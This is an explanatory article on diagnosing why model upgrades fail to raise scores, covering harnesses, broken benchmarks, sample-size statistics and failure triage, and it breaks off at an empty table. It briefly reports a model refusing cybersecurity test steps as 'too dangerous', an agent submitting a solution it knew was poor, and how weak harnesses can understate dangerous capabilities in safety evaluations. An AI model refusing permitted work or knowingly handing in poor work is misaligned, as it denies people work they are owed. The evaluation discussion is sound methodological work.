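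The claim is better supported when the models' scores are close. On a public leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro that Zhang and colleagues cite, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness. Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points. The standard harness may have been an unusually poor match for Opus 4.5, though, because the Center for AI Safety got 51.4% from the same model with only a command line. *How good is your harness?* finds that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, choosing the best harness raises scores about as much as choosing the best model.

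The claim also holds for very small models, and wherever a harness is faulty or lacks something essential. Most cases in which a harness lowered a model's score by 30 points or more involve a small model, a bad adapter, or a model that kept trying to call a missing tool. Most of the sceptical results come from code-repair harnesses that developers have had years to refine. An in-house application, with prompts and tools that only a few people have tested, may be much closer to the first group than to the second, but this is a guess because no study has compared many such applications.

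"Leverage" can also mean how much a company is able to change, rather than a share of variance. A company can change its own harness at any time, but it usually can't change what a model has learned. A five-point improvement from the harness is worth having even if the next model will bring ten.

Some failures persist in every harness tested. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four open models in five harnesses on 156 cases in a simulated bank with rules based on EU law. Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across the harnesses. One model's score varied by 11.5 points and its rank fell from first to last, while another's score hardly changed. But in all five harnesses, the models often failed to work out whether a customer was still within the 14 days allowed for cancelling a loan. In one harness, a second copy of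 the model reviewed every action. This reduced overall rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% but didn't help with the 14-day rule, presumably because the reviewer made the same mistake. None of the harnesses did the date arithmetic for the model, and Huyut had switched off the models' reasoning. A tool that counts days might have solved the problem, so even this failure may be partly due to the harness.

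A score therefore measures a model and harness together. To compare models fairly, Zhang and colleagues recommend either running them all in one named harness or varying both model and harness and publishing all the results. The first method gives a clear ranking, but only for that harness, as the Princeton team discovered with CORE-Agent. Other settings can also still differ. The three leading entries on Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* all use mini-SWE-agent, but Opus 5.5 (39.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (36.8%) ran at high reasoning effort and Fable 5.1 (34.7%) at medium. Readers can't tell from the table whether Fable 5.1 is the weakest of the three at this work or only had less time to think.

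### How a weak harness can hide a dangerous ability

A company that tests a model in an unsuitable harness misses a benefit, but a safety evaluator who does so may report that the model can't carry out a cyberattack or automate AI research when it could in a better harness. Someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the harness, so safety evaluators need to know the best result anyone could get from the model. Each harness they try gives only a lower bound on that result, provided the scoring is sound and the model hasn't cheated.

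METR bases its risk judgements partly on a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350, and concluded that the model was a low-risk step beyond its predecessors. If the harness had held the model back, the true horizon could be longer and the conclusion less secure.

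METR mostly uses two general harnesses of its own. ReAct is a simple loop. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Sceptics have asked whether models would reach longer time horizons with Claude Code and Codex, which large companies have put far more work into. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with two models. The analysis redrew the sample at random many times and counted how often each harness came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

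Judging from the run records, the commercial harnesses may have had no advantage because developers built them for users who check in on the work, and METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wished. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, noticed at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. To check whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, the researcher quadrupled its budget, which barely changed the result.

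This is reassuring about those two models but is weaker evidence about others. The researcher used GPT-5 rather than the version specialised for Codex, which might do better in that harness, though probably not by more than a factor of two. METR's connections to both harnesses were also still rough. METR concedes in its reply to the essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* that the measure is imprecise, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

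In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, and METR's comparison used the better harness for each model. An evaluator with only one of these harnesses would have understated one of the models. The 25-point gap that the Center for AI Safety found for GPT-5 suggests how large such an error could be. Codex had no advantage over Triframe on METR's tasks, but it did much better than Terminus-2, another general-purpose harness, on SWE-Bench Pro. These results come from different tasks, but they suggest that generic harnesses may not be equally good.

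In a study of six models that Huyut cites, the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in measured safety. That study used question-and-answer tests, which mostly record how a model responds to a question. The result may not apply to tests of whether a model can complete a dangerous project over many hours, because a harness has many more chances to interfere on long tasks.

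## When is the test or the task the limit, and not the harness?

Even in an excellent harness, a better model will show little improvement if the test has no room for a higher score. Jeremy Hadfield said in a talk at Anthropic's Code with Claude conference in 2026 that this often happens to customers who try a new model early. According to Sozai's transcript, they run their existing eval, see a gain of 1% and are unimpressed. They then spend another week giving the model harder and harder tasks, and realise that their eval is out of date.

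An eval can be saturated well below 100%. In Hadfield's example, a model scores 90% and the remaining 10% of the tasks are impossible, unfair or beyond every current model, so a company has no room to improve its score even if it thinks it has ten points left to gain.

Hadfield named no customers and gave no scores, and Anthropic benefits when customers blame their tests rather than its models. Hadfield also didn't say whether these customers had tried the harder tasks on the old model. Without that comparison, a week of good results shows that the new model is capable, but not that it is better than the old one.

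### Where the ceiling really is

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 GitHub issues, is a public example of this. Hadfield said that Claude models' scores on it had risen from about 60% to 87% in a year, and that Anthropic no longer uses it. The number of issues solved rose by less than half and the number of failures fell to about a third, although Hadfield described the change as solving three times more issues. Near the top of the scale, it is better to count failures, because a rise from 96% to 98% looks small but halves the number of failures.

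OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were at fault. It audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that repaired every bug correctly might therefore score no more than about 84%.

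Opus 4.7's 87% is above that supposed ceiling. It failed about 65 tasks, so it must have passed at least 17 of the 82 with faulty tests. Some of those passes may be luck, since a repair can still pass a faulty test if it happens to resemble the stored one. OpenAI's other finding suggests another explanation, that models were trained on some of the tasks and their solutions. In that case, a new model can score higher on the benchmark without being any better at working on a company's own code.

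OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit found almost 30% of the benchmark's tests "broken", according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. If all of those tests reject correct work, a model that solves every task correctly would score only about 70%.

A company's own eval can have the same faults that CORE-Bench had in its grading. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a known answer that passes every check, to prove that the task can be solved. It also suggests closely examining any task that a leading model fails on every one of many attempts, because a broken task is a more likely cause than an incapable model.

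### Tests that ought to stay flat

Some evals should have a score near 100%. Anthropic calls these regression evals, and they check that an application still handles everything it used to. Capability evals, which are meant to show progress, should start with a low score. Once an application does well on a capability eval, Anthropic lets those tasks "graduate" into the regression set, where a drop in score means something has broken.

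If a company keeps moving solved tasks into its regression suite without writing harder ones, after a year or two it has only regression tests. The old and new models both pass 99% of them, which suggests that the switch is safe but doesn't show whether it would improve the application. Descript, which makes video-editing software, avoids this by running separate suites to check for regressions and to measure improvement.

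Anthropic's example of a misleading test comes from Qodo, a startup whose product reviews code. Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its one-shot coding evals, which gave the model a single attempt at each answer, didn't capture the model's gains on longer and more complex tasks. Qodo then built an evaluation framework in which the model works as an agent, and Anthropic says this gave a much clearer picture of progress.

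Anthropic tells this story in its advice on saturation but gives no scores, so Qodo's old evals may or may not have been near their ceiling. Either way, they could have missed the gain. In a one-shot test, the model can't run its code, see an error and try again, so the test doesn't measure how much better it has become at recovering from errors. In effect, the eval had a poorer harness than the work it was supposed to represent. This is a good reason to follow Anthropic's advice that the agent in an eval should function roughly as it does in production.

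A team that rebuilds an eval because a new model scored badly can keep changing the tasks until the model looks good. The team can remove most of this risk by choosing the harder tasks from real failures before seeing the new model's answers, and by running both models on them.

### Too few tasks to see a small gain

A test can also have too few tasks to distinguish the top models, even when their scores leave plenty of room for improvement. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) uses the word "stagnation" when the top models are statistically indistinguishable, and "saturation" only when they are also close to the highest observed score. Adding tasks of the same kind can help with stagnation but not with saturation.

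Suppose the old model solves 90% of a company's 200 tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, and for pass-or-fail tasks its formula is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 2.1 points

Here *p* is the score and *n* is the number of tasks. If each model were tested on its own independent sample of tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √2 times as large, or 3.0 points, and the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points either way. A true gain of 2 points would be statistically significant only about one time in ten. Roughly a quarter of the time, the new model would score no higher than the old one, despite being better.

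Companies normally give both models the same tasks, and a comparison task by task takes advantage of this. If both models solve a task, or both fail it, the task can't show which is better, so only the disagreements matter. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only the new model solves and *c* the number that only the old one solves:

gain = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

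Plantenberg and Damonte (2026) give counts that can be used in this formula in *From Leaderboards to Model Profiles*. They work at JetBrains, and they ran Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 523 tasks in Junie, the company's coding agent. Opus solved 267 tasks and Gemini solved 254. The two models had the same result on 430 tasks, Opus alone solved 53, and Gemini alone solved 40. Opus's lead is 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1 points if the runs are treated as independent and 1.8 points with the paired formula. Even with the smaller standard error, the true difference could be anywhere from 1 point in Gemini's favour to 6 points in Opus's. McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists for paired pass-or-fail results, gives *p* = 0.18.

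So how many tasks would a 2-point gain need? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula. For pass-or-fail tasks with one run per model, it becomes

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²)/*δ*²

where *δ* is the true gain and *d* is the share of tasks on which the models disagree. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there isn't one. The table assumes that the old model solves 90% and the new one 92%.

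| Comparison | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Different tasks for each model | about 3,200 |
| Same tasks; of every 100, only the new model solves 6 and only the old one 4 | about 1,950 |
| Same tasks; of every 100, only the new model solves 3 and only the old one 1 | about 780 |

A company can't know the disagreement rate before it has run both models, but it can estimate the paired standard error with a rule of thumb. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most evals the paired standard error is about the same as the standard error of a single model's score. For the JetBrains data, this rule would have predicted 2.2 points, a little more than the actual 1.8. With 50 tasks and an old model that solves 70% of them, it implies that a team can reliably detect only gains of about 18 points or more. Anthropic recommends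 starting with 20 to 50 tasks, which makes sense for a new application, where each change tends to have a large effect, but the same set will be nearly useless for judging an upgrade two years later.

Running each task several times and averaging the results also helps. Wang finds that in paired comparisons, the noise from rerunning the same task is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points to pass a significance test without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. However, averaging can't correct for tasks that don't resemble what customers ask.

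Miller suggests that new evals should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a 3-point gain. The example mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between the models. The paper's stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 727 questions. A minimum of 1,000 is still reasonable as a round number.

A test needs even more tasks when the tasks are related. If a company builds its 200 tasks from 20 customer conversations, they provide far less evidence than 200 unrelated tasks would, because a model that misunderstands one conversation will probably fail all the questions about it. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error.

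Few published comparisons include these calculations. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for doing them, reanalysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. For a company, "no significant gain" can mean very different things. A measured gain of 1 point rules out a large benefit if the margin of error is 1 point either way, but if the margin is 6 points, the true gain could be as large as 7 points, which the company would gladly pay for.

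### Improvements that the score leaves out

A pass-or-fail score can also stay the same when switching models changes the number of steps and the cost. On one of JetBrains' private benchmarks, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved the same number of tasks. Opus took an average of 184 steps and cost $2.79 per run, while Gemini took 271 steps and cost $1.24.

Both models failed 216 of the 523 tasks, but in more than 85% of those runs the model had at least partly identified the cause of the bug. In one task, both models found that a text was too long for the program to process, but cut off the end instead of splitting it into pieces. A newer model that came close to a correct repair would still score zero. Anthropic recommends partial credit because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately.

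Partial credit introduces its own errors because each part must be judged. Plantenberg and Damonte used language models as judges and warn that the models may mark down a valid repair for differing from the single reference solution.

### Work with no room left

Even a large, fair and well-graded test will show no gain if the old model already did the work as well as anyone needs. The best-known argument that this happens in business comes from Fin, the company formerly called Intercom, whose AI agent of the same name answers customers' support questions.

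Fin's *General intelligence isn't the bottleneck* reports that the company's agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and that the company tested three later models, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5. None did better than Sonnet 4.0 at the agent's main job, which is to answer questions from relevant help articles that software has found. Fergal Reid, Fin's chief AI officer, compares this to a clothes shop choosing between a Nobel Prize-winning physicist and a shop assistant with 20 years of experience. The physicist is cleverer, but beyond a certain point, being cleverer doesn't help someone sell clothes.

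In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Customer Service Revolution*, Reid said that Fin's resolution rate, the share of queries that it resolves according to the customer, had risen from about 35% to 65% in two years. (VentureBeat gives a starting rate of 23%.) He attributed only a couple of those 30 points to better general models. The rest came from work around the models, such as rewriting prompts and improving how the software finds and ranks articles, with live trials to measure the changes. Reid thought that models at the level of GPT-4, released in 2023, were probably already good enough for a large part of customer service.

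For work like that, new models mostly help by cutting costs. One of Fin's steps condenses a customer's rambling message into a clear question before the search. Chain of Thought's *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Open Models* reports that Intercom was spending $250,000 a month on a GPT model for this step, and saved almost all of it by training a small open model as a replacement.

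Fin's later results show, however, that its main job was not saturated. In 2026 the company replaced Sonnet 4.0 with Apex, an open model it had trained further on its support conversations. The company told VentureBeat that Apex resolved 73.1% of issues, compared with 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 and 69.6% for Sonnet 4.6. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* reports that the resolution rate at one large gaming customer rose overnight from 68% to 75%. No model could have added those seven points if Sonnet 4.0 had already been answering every question that could be answered, so improvement was possible, but the newer general models weren't achieving it.

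Training on the particular job evidently brought an improvement that general progress in models had not. The contrast is less clear for the next version, Apex 2.0, because its base model also improved. Fin says it resolves 8.6% more issues than the first Apex and credits both the stronger base model and new training data, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

Reid's claim in the interview was narrower than the slogan. Reid said that answering a question from an article was nearly solved, but that deciding on refunds under a vague policy, while operating several other systems, was "still a frontier task". Reid also said that refunds have to be right 100 times out of 100, not 99. A model that is right 99% of the time would get through 100 refunds without a mistake only about 37% of the time, so an application may still have a lot to gain from a better model when test scores are near the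 maximum. Fin found Sonnet 5 the best of the general models it tested for such multi-step requests. Mercor's *Claude Sonnet 5 earns #3 spot on APEX-SWE* reports that the model also scored 8.8 points higher than its predecessor on long banking and consulting tasks, where scores were still below 50%.

Fin has a strong commercial interest in this argument. It sells an agent whose main distinction is now its own model, which costs about a fifth as much to run as the leading general models. Its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, wrote that a company using the same off-the-shelf model as its competitors has "no durable differentiation". All the figures come from Fin. The company won't say which open model it built its own from, and it gives no scores for the test in which three newer Claude models failed to beat Sonnet 4.0.

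On the other hand, Fin charges $0.99 for each issue it resolves. While it was still renting models from OpenAI and Anthropic, a model that resolved more issues would have raised its income, so it had a strong incentive to find any improvement. That makes the flat result more believable than Fin's explanation for it.

The harness could also be the cause. Fin's engineers had tuned 10 to 15 prompts over several years, and the company doesn't say whether they adapted them for each newer Claude model. A model that receives a few selected articles and a narrow instruction also has little chance to use better planning. Reid said in 2025 that the team had built prototypes of a freer design that lets the model choose its own tools, and was fairly confident that switching would have made the answers worse. That is evidence against the harness being the cause, but only for the models of that time.

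### Two flat lines with different causes

In this invented example, a support desk tests its agent on 100 conversations. The help pages and order records contain what it needs to resolve 70 of them. Company policy requires a person to decide another 20, and the last 10 depend on facts that nobody recorded. The old model resolves 68 and the new one 69.

More tools, more context and a better prompt could add one conversation at most to the score of 69%, though an engineer might reasonably suspect the harness when seeing that score. To get past 70%, the company would have to change its policy or start recording the missing facts. For the problem of missing facts, Fin sells its customers a dashboard that traces poor answers to gaps in content, data or actions.

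Whether the task or the harness is the limit depends on what the company can change. If an application isn't allowed to read a recorded delivery date, the harness is the limit, but if the courier never recorded the date, the task is. A requirement for human approval can be either kind of limit. If the law requires a person's signature, the task is the limit. If a cautious manager wrote the rule for a much weaker model, it is part of the harness, because the company can reconsider it.

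In all these cases, the new model scores no better than the old one, but engineers can tell the cases apart by changing the harness or the tasks. If the harness is the limit, a better harness raises the new model's score more than the old one's. If the test is saturated, a better harness changes little, but harder tasks from the same application show a difference between the models. If the work itself leaves no room for improvement, neither change reveals a gain, and an expert with the same information and authority would do no better.

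An application can reach two of these limits, one after the other. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* reports how well coding agents handle 21 tasks in Next.js, a framework for building websites, first without and then with a documentation file they can read.

| Model, in Claude Code | Without the file | With the file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 100% |
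| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 100% |

Without the file, Opus 4.6 solved only one more task than Sonnet 4.6. Missing information was clearly holding both models back, since adding the file let Sonnet solve seven more tasks and Opus six more. Both models then solved all 21 tasks, so upgrading to Opus gained nothing. Further work on the harness could not raise either model's score on this test, and an engineer would need harder tasks to find out whether Opus 4.6 is worth its higher price.

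## How does a team find out which part is the bottleneck?

A team can usually find the cause with a short series of checks, starting with the easiest. In an invented example, an energy supplier tests an assistant that answers customers' questions about their bills on 200 tasks from past conversations. The old model solves 150 of them. A new model, which is far ahead on public benchmarks, solves 152.

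### Check the noise and the grading

The supplier's engineers first run the old model twice more with nothing changed. It solves 148 tasks and then 153, so a gain of two is no larger than the variation between identical runs. The models may still differ, but the engineers can't tell from the totals, so they have to look at individual tasks.

The engineers give the 50 failed answers to a colleague in the billing department, who finds that six are right. In one, the stored answer was "£41.20" and the assistant had written "41 pounds and 20 pence". If most of the 50 had been right, the test would be the bottleneck, and the engineers would need to fix the grader before changing the harness. Here the new model gave the same six correct answers, so both models' scores rise by six and the gain is still two.

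Anthropic describes subtler faults. In some of METR's tasks, the instructions gave a target score, but the grader required a higher one. Claude models stopped at the target and failed, while models that ignored it did better. In a flight-booking test, Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result than the stored answer. As on CORE-Bench, faults like these can lower the better model's score the most.

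Such faults were common in the airline section of *τ*-bench, a customer service benchmark. In this section, an agent helps a simulated customer while following a written policy and using a database of bookings. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) looked for tasks that nearly every model failed, and for tasks on which the more capable models did worse. It used two AI models to judge whether the failed runs deserved to pass, then checked every task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty. In nine, the expected answer broke the airline's own policy, for instance by cancelling a ticket that didn't qualify for cancellation. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

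The researchers estimated how often each of 13 models would solve a task five times out of five. The average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, so by this measure the benchmark had understated performance by nearly 50%. The two averages imply a score of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. However, removing tasks that almost every model fails raises the average whatever the reason for the failures, and the faulty tasks might be harder than the other 25 even after correction. The result does establish that half of the benchmark could hardly register an improvement.

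### Read the failed runs

An ordinary program often stops with an error where something went wrong, but an agent can carry on and produce a plausible wrong answer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. An engineer therefore reads a trace backwards, from the wrong answer to the step that led to it.

A team can read fifty traces in full, but a live application may produce thousands a day. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest sampling runs that hit a limit or a tool error, tasks that the agent solves on some attempts but not others, and cases where it fails an easy task after solving harder ones. The team can also search the traces for phrases such as "command not found", which suggests a missing tool, or "permission denied", which suggests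 a missing permission. Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, advise dealing with faults in the environment before judging the model, because these faults can distort the measurement.

In one example, a model scored unexpectedly low on 40 cybersecurity challenges. The traces showed that it declined key steps as "too dangerous" or gave up halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" found only a few of these refusals because models phrased them in many ways. The low score was partly due to the model's unwillingness to do the tasks, which a better tool would not have changed.

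Successful runs are worth reading too. If timeouts occur in half of the failed runs and half of the successful ones, they are probably not the cause of the failures. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends making this comparison before attributing failures to a cause, and warns that even a clear difference doesn't prove the cause without an experiment.

Teams also need to sort tool errors by cause. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain how Cursor does this. Cursor treats any error of an unknown type as a bug in the harness. Errors of known types can have different causes. For example, a text search may time out because the search tool is slow or because the model wrote an inefficient query for a very large codebase. Cursor therefore records the normal error rate for each tool and each model, and investigates when errors rise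 well above that rate. If only the new model showed a jump in invalid requests to one tool after an upgrade, that would suggest that the tool's format doesn't suit that model.

### Ask what the model had to work with

Stuart Sy, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said in an interview that "for the most part, model intelligence isn't the bottleneck". Sy thinks models can already do the work teams want, but usually lack the tools or context for it. Arize's *Why better models don’t fix every agent failure*, an article based on the interview, lists four questions to ask about a failed run before changing the model.

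- Did the agent receive the documents, records and tool results it needed? If not, the harness is the limit, unless nobody ever recorded the missing fact.
- Were the necessary tools available, in a form the model could use? If not, the engineer should repair the tool or its description.
- Did a call fail, time out or return nothing, and did the model take the empty result as fact? If so, the harness needs to report the failure clearly.
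- Could a person with the same context and tools have finished the job? If so, the model itself becomes the main suspect.

The last check works only if the person sees exactly what the model saw. A billing clerk who opens the usual customer screen will solve many tasks that the assistant couldn't have solved. An experienced clerk may also succeed only because they know a rule that the company never wrote down. The list leaves out conflicting instructions. An engineer has to look for these separately, because a sensible person would often ignore the outdated instruction.

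Sy gives no count to support the general claim, and both companies have a commercial interest in it. OpenAI sells the models, and Arize sells software for recording and examining traces. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary results for a small model. The paper introduces HarnessFix, a system that reads failed runs, finds recurring faults in the harness and repairs them. On four benchmarks, the repairs raised GPT-5 mini's score by 6 to 18 points. Replacing GPT-5 mini with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the unrepaired harness raised the score by 16 to 24 points, a larger gain than the repairs produced on every benchmark. Sy's claim is more plausible for a company that already uses one of the strongest models.

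### Look for failures too rare for the test

Sy also described a system in which about one in every 30 to 50 conversations stopped. The system raised no error, and no obviously wrong answer appeared on a dashboard. The article doesn't identify the cause.

A small eval can easily miss such a fault. If each run has a chance *p* of stopping, the chance that *n* runs include no stop is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 20 tasks run once each, the chance of missing the fault is 51% if one conversation in 30 stops and 67% if one in 50 does. With 50 tasks, it is 18% and 36%. For a 95% chance of seeing even one stop, a team would need about 90 runs at the higher rate or 150 at the lower, and it might well dismiss a single stop as an accident. At these rates, an application with 5,000 conversations a day would have about 100 to 170 stops daily.

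These figures also depend on test tasks stopping as often as real conversations do. If the fault appears only after a customer's tenth message and every test task ends after the third, no number of runs will reveal it. Arize recommends finding such cases in the traces of live conversations and adding them to the eval with a narrow criterion for that specific failure. For Sy's system, the criterion might be that every conversation ends with an answer or a handover to a person.

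### Sort the failures by cause

The energy supplier's engineers have now read all 50 of the old model's failures and given each one a cause.

| Cause | Tasks | Share of the test | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 18 | 9 points | The assistant can't open the meter readings |
| Tool errors | 11 | 5.5 points | The tariff lookup times out and returns an empty list |
| Conflicting instructions | 7 | 3.5 points | One line says to offer a payment plan, another says never to discuss debt |
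| Wrong grading | 6 | 3 points | The grader rejects a correct amount |
| Model errors | 8 | 4 points | The model has both readings but bills for the wrong months |
| **Total** | **50** | **25 points** | |

A better model that corrects only the old model's errors can solve at most 8 more tasks, which would add 4 points. The three kinds of harness fault account for 36 failed tasks, or 18 points, so working on the harness looks like the better use of the next month.

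The limit of 4 points applies only if the new model corrects nothing but the old model's own errors. A stronger model might also complete some tasks where the old one failed because of missing information or a tool error. For example, it might find the readings in an old email that the customer pasted into the chat, or retry a tariff lookup that works on the second attempt. If it did so in 12 of the 29 tasks with missing information or tool errors, and corrected all 8 model errors, it would gain 10 points with no change to the harness.

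A new model can also fail tasks that the old one solved. When the supplier's engineers compare the two models task by task, they find that the new one corrected six of the eight model errors and got around three harness faults, but introduced seven new failures. This accounts for the net gain of two tasks they started with (6 + 3 − 7 = 2). In all seven new failures, the model had followed an old instruction in the prompt to hand over any customer who mentioned a complaint. The old model had mostly ignored that instruction.

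### One faulty harness, two models

A randomised test at the software company Funnel shows how much the choice of model can affect this kind of sorting. Funnel's internal agent, Reef, answers questions from company data. Each new task in the test went to either GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Catovic, 2026) reports the averages.

| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
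|---|---|---|
| Time per model call | 7.8 seconds | 18.1 seconds |
| Tool calls per task | 19 | 11 |

GLM answered each call in less than half the time but took 14% longer to finish a task. In two runs it repeated a successful database query, 113 times in one and 254 times in the other. In one of these runs, the tool showed only the first 20 rows of the result, and the model kept running the query to get the rest. Funnel also found that some tool descriptions were ambiguous and some saved instructions named database tables and fields that didn't exist. Opus got around most of these problems in the same harness.

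Both the harness and the model were limiting these runs, and Funnel could have removed most of the trouble by improving either one. Opus handled most of the harness faults, so an engineer who had only its traces might never have noticed them. With only GLM's traces, an engineer would have correctly labelled the runs as harness faults, but might have wrongly concluded that a stronger model wouldn't help. Funnel kept GLM, which Catovic says now works well, and later moved to GLM-5.3.

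Catovic doesn't say how many tasks the test included or how often each model answered correctly. The figures are good evidence of wasted steps, but they don't show how much the faults lowered the quality of the answers.

Catovic advises labeling previews as previews, stopping repeated identical calls, and checking saved instructions against the real database. A monitor that counts only errors would have missed the 254 queries because all of them succeeded.

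### Supply the missing piece and run the task again

A label is only a guess about the cause until someone tests it. For the 18 tasks labeled as missing information, the supplier's engineers paste the meter readings into the context where a working harness would have put them, then rerun the old model. It solves 13. They also rerun the 18 tasks without the readings, because some failed tasks succeed on a second attempt with no changes, and the model solves two. The missing readings therefore account for about 11 of the 18 failures.

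The five tasks that still fail have at least one more cause. When the engineers give the new model the same readings, it solves 17 of the 18 tasks, so in most of those five the other cause was the old model's reasoning. If the readings had helped neither model, the label would have been wrong, and the engineers would have avoided building a connection to the meter system that didn't help. The pasted text must contain only what the harness could provide, because an added note such as "the March reading was an estimate" may give away the answer.

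Some researchers have automated this kind of test. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes DoVer, a method that generates a hypothesis about why a run failed, changes the run's state at an intermediate step, and checks whether the failure disappears. The missing piece can also be as simple as a software package. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites researchers at Transluce who raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

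Once a repair works by hand, the team has to build it into the harness and check that it doesn't break anything else. Arize recommends changing one thing at a time, rerunning the same cases, and keeping the change only if the eval improves. The rerun should include tasks that already passed. Chen and colleagues accepted a repair only if it fixed the fault without breaking too many of these tasks. When they dropped this check, the final score on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, was 55.6% instead of 61.7%.

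### Raise the limits

If many runs end at the step limit, or the reasoning effort is set low, engineers should raise that setting and run both models again. OpenAI advises customers moving from GPT-5.6 Terra to GPT-6.1 Terra to start by comparing the two at the same reasoning effort. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI suggests keeping the current effort as the baseline and then trying one level lower, which suits a company that wants to save money. A team looking for a bottleneck should also try higher levels, even ones too slow or expensive for customers.

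If only the new model improves, the old setting was hiding its advantage. If both improve equally, the setting was lowering both scores but wasn't the reason the upgrade seemed to make no difference. Some improvement is likely in any case. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites a study of cyberattack tests in which performance kept rising by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in tokens used, up to 50 million. On such tasks, almost any affordable limit lowers the score a little.

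The traces show whether a higher step limit is worth trying. A run that ended while the model was still making progress might have succeeded with more steps. GLM ran one query 254 times, and with more steps it would probably have kept repeating it.

### Cut the prompt to its minimum

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to treat the model as a new family to tune for, not as a drop-in replacement. It advises them to start from "the smallest prompt that preserves the product contract" (the behaviour that customers and the company depend on), then adjust the reasoning effort, answer length and tool descriptions.

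The energy supplier's prompt has grown to 1,200 words. Its engineers cut it to 150 words covering the assistant's purpose, the details it may disclose and the largest credit it may offer. With the shorter prompt, the new model solves six of the seven tasks that only the old model had solved before. If the score had fallen, some of the deleted lines would still have been useful, and the engineers would have restored them in groups to find out which.

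Instructions about style are as suspect as instructions about the work. GPT-6.2 models write more concisely by default, so OpenAI recommends reconsidering lines such as "be concise". If told to be brief, a model that already is may leave out something the customer needs.

Deleting one line at a time from the full prompt is a weaker test because it can miss harm that two lines cause together. Anthropic used this method to find the word limits that had made Claude Code worse in spring 2026, but it says the limits did their damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. The effect was also small. On 200 tasks, a 3% drop is six tasks, which the supplier could easily mistake for random variation between runs. Its engineers would learn more from repeatedly running the few tasks that an instruction affects than from running the whole test once.

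A team that changes only the prompt, because it is the easiest part of a harness to change, may miss much of the possible improvement. In Chen and colleagues' tests with GPT-5 mini, prompt changes alone raised the GAIA score from 43.3% to 50.6%, while HarnessFix raised it to 61.7% when it could change any part of the harness. On command-line tasks, prompt changes added one point and the full set of repairs added nine.

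### Run both models in a plain harness

The most direct test is to run both the old and new models in the current harness and in a plain one. The plain harness has a simple loop, a few general tools, a short prompt and generous limits. It needs access to the same data, or more if the engineers suspect something is missing. The new model's gain over the old one in each harness suggests where the bottleneck is.

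| Gain in the present harness | Gain in the plain harness | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
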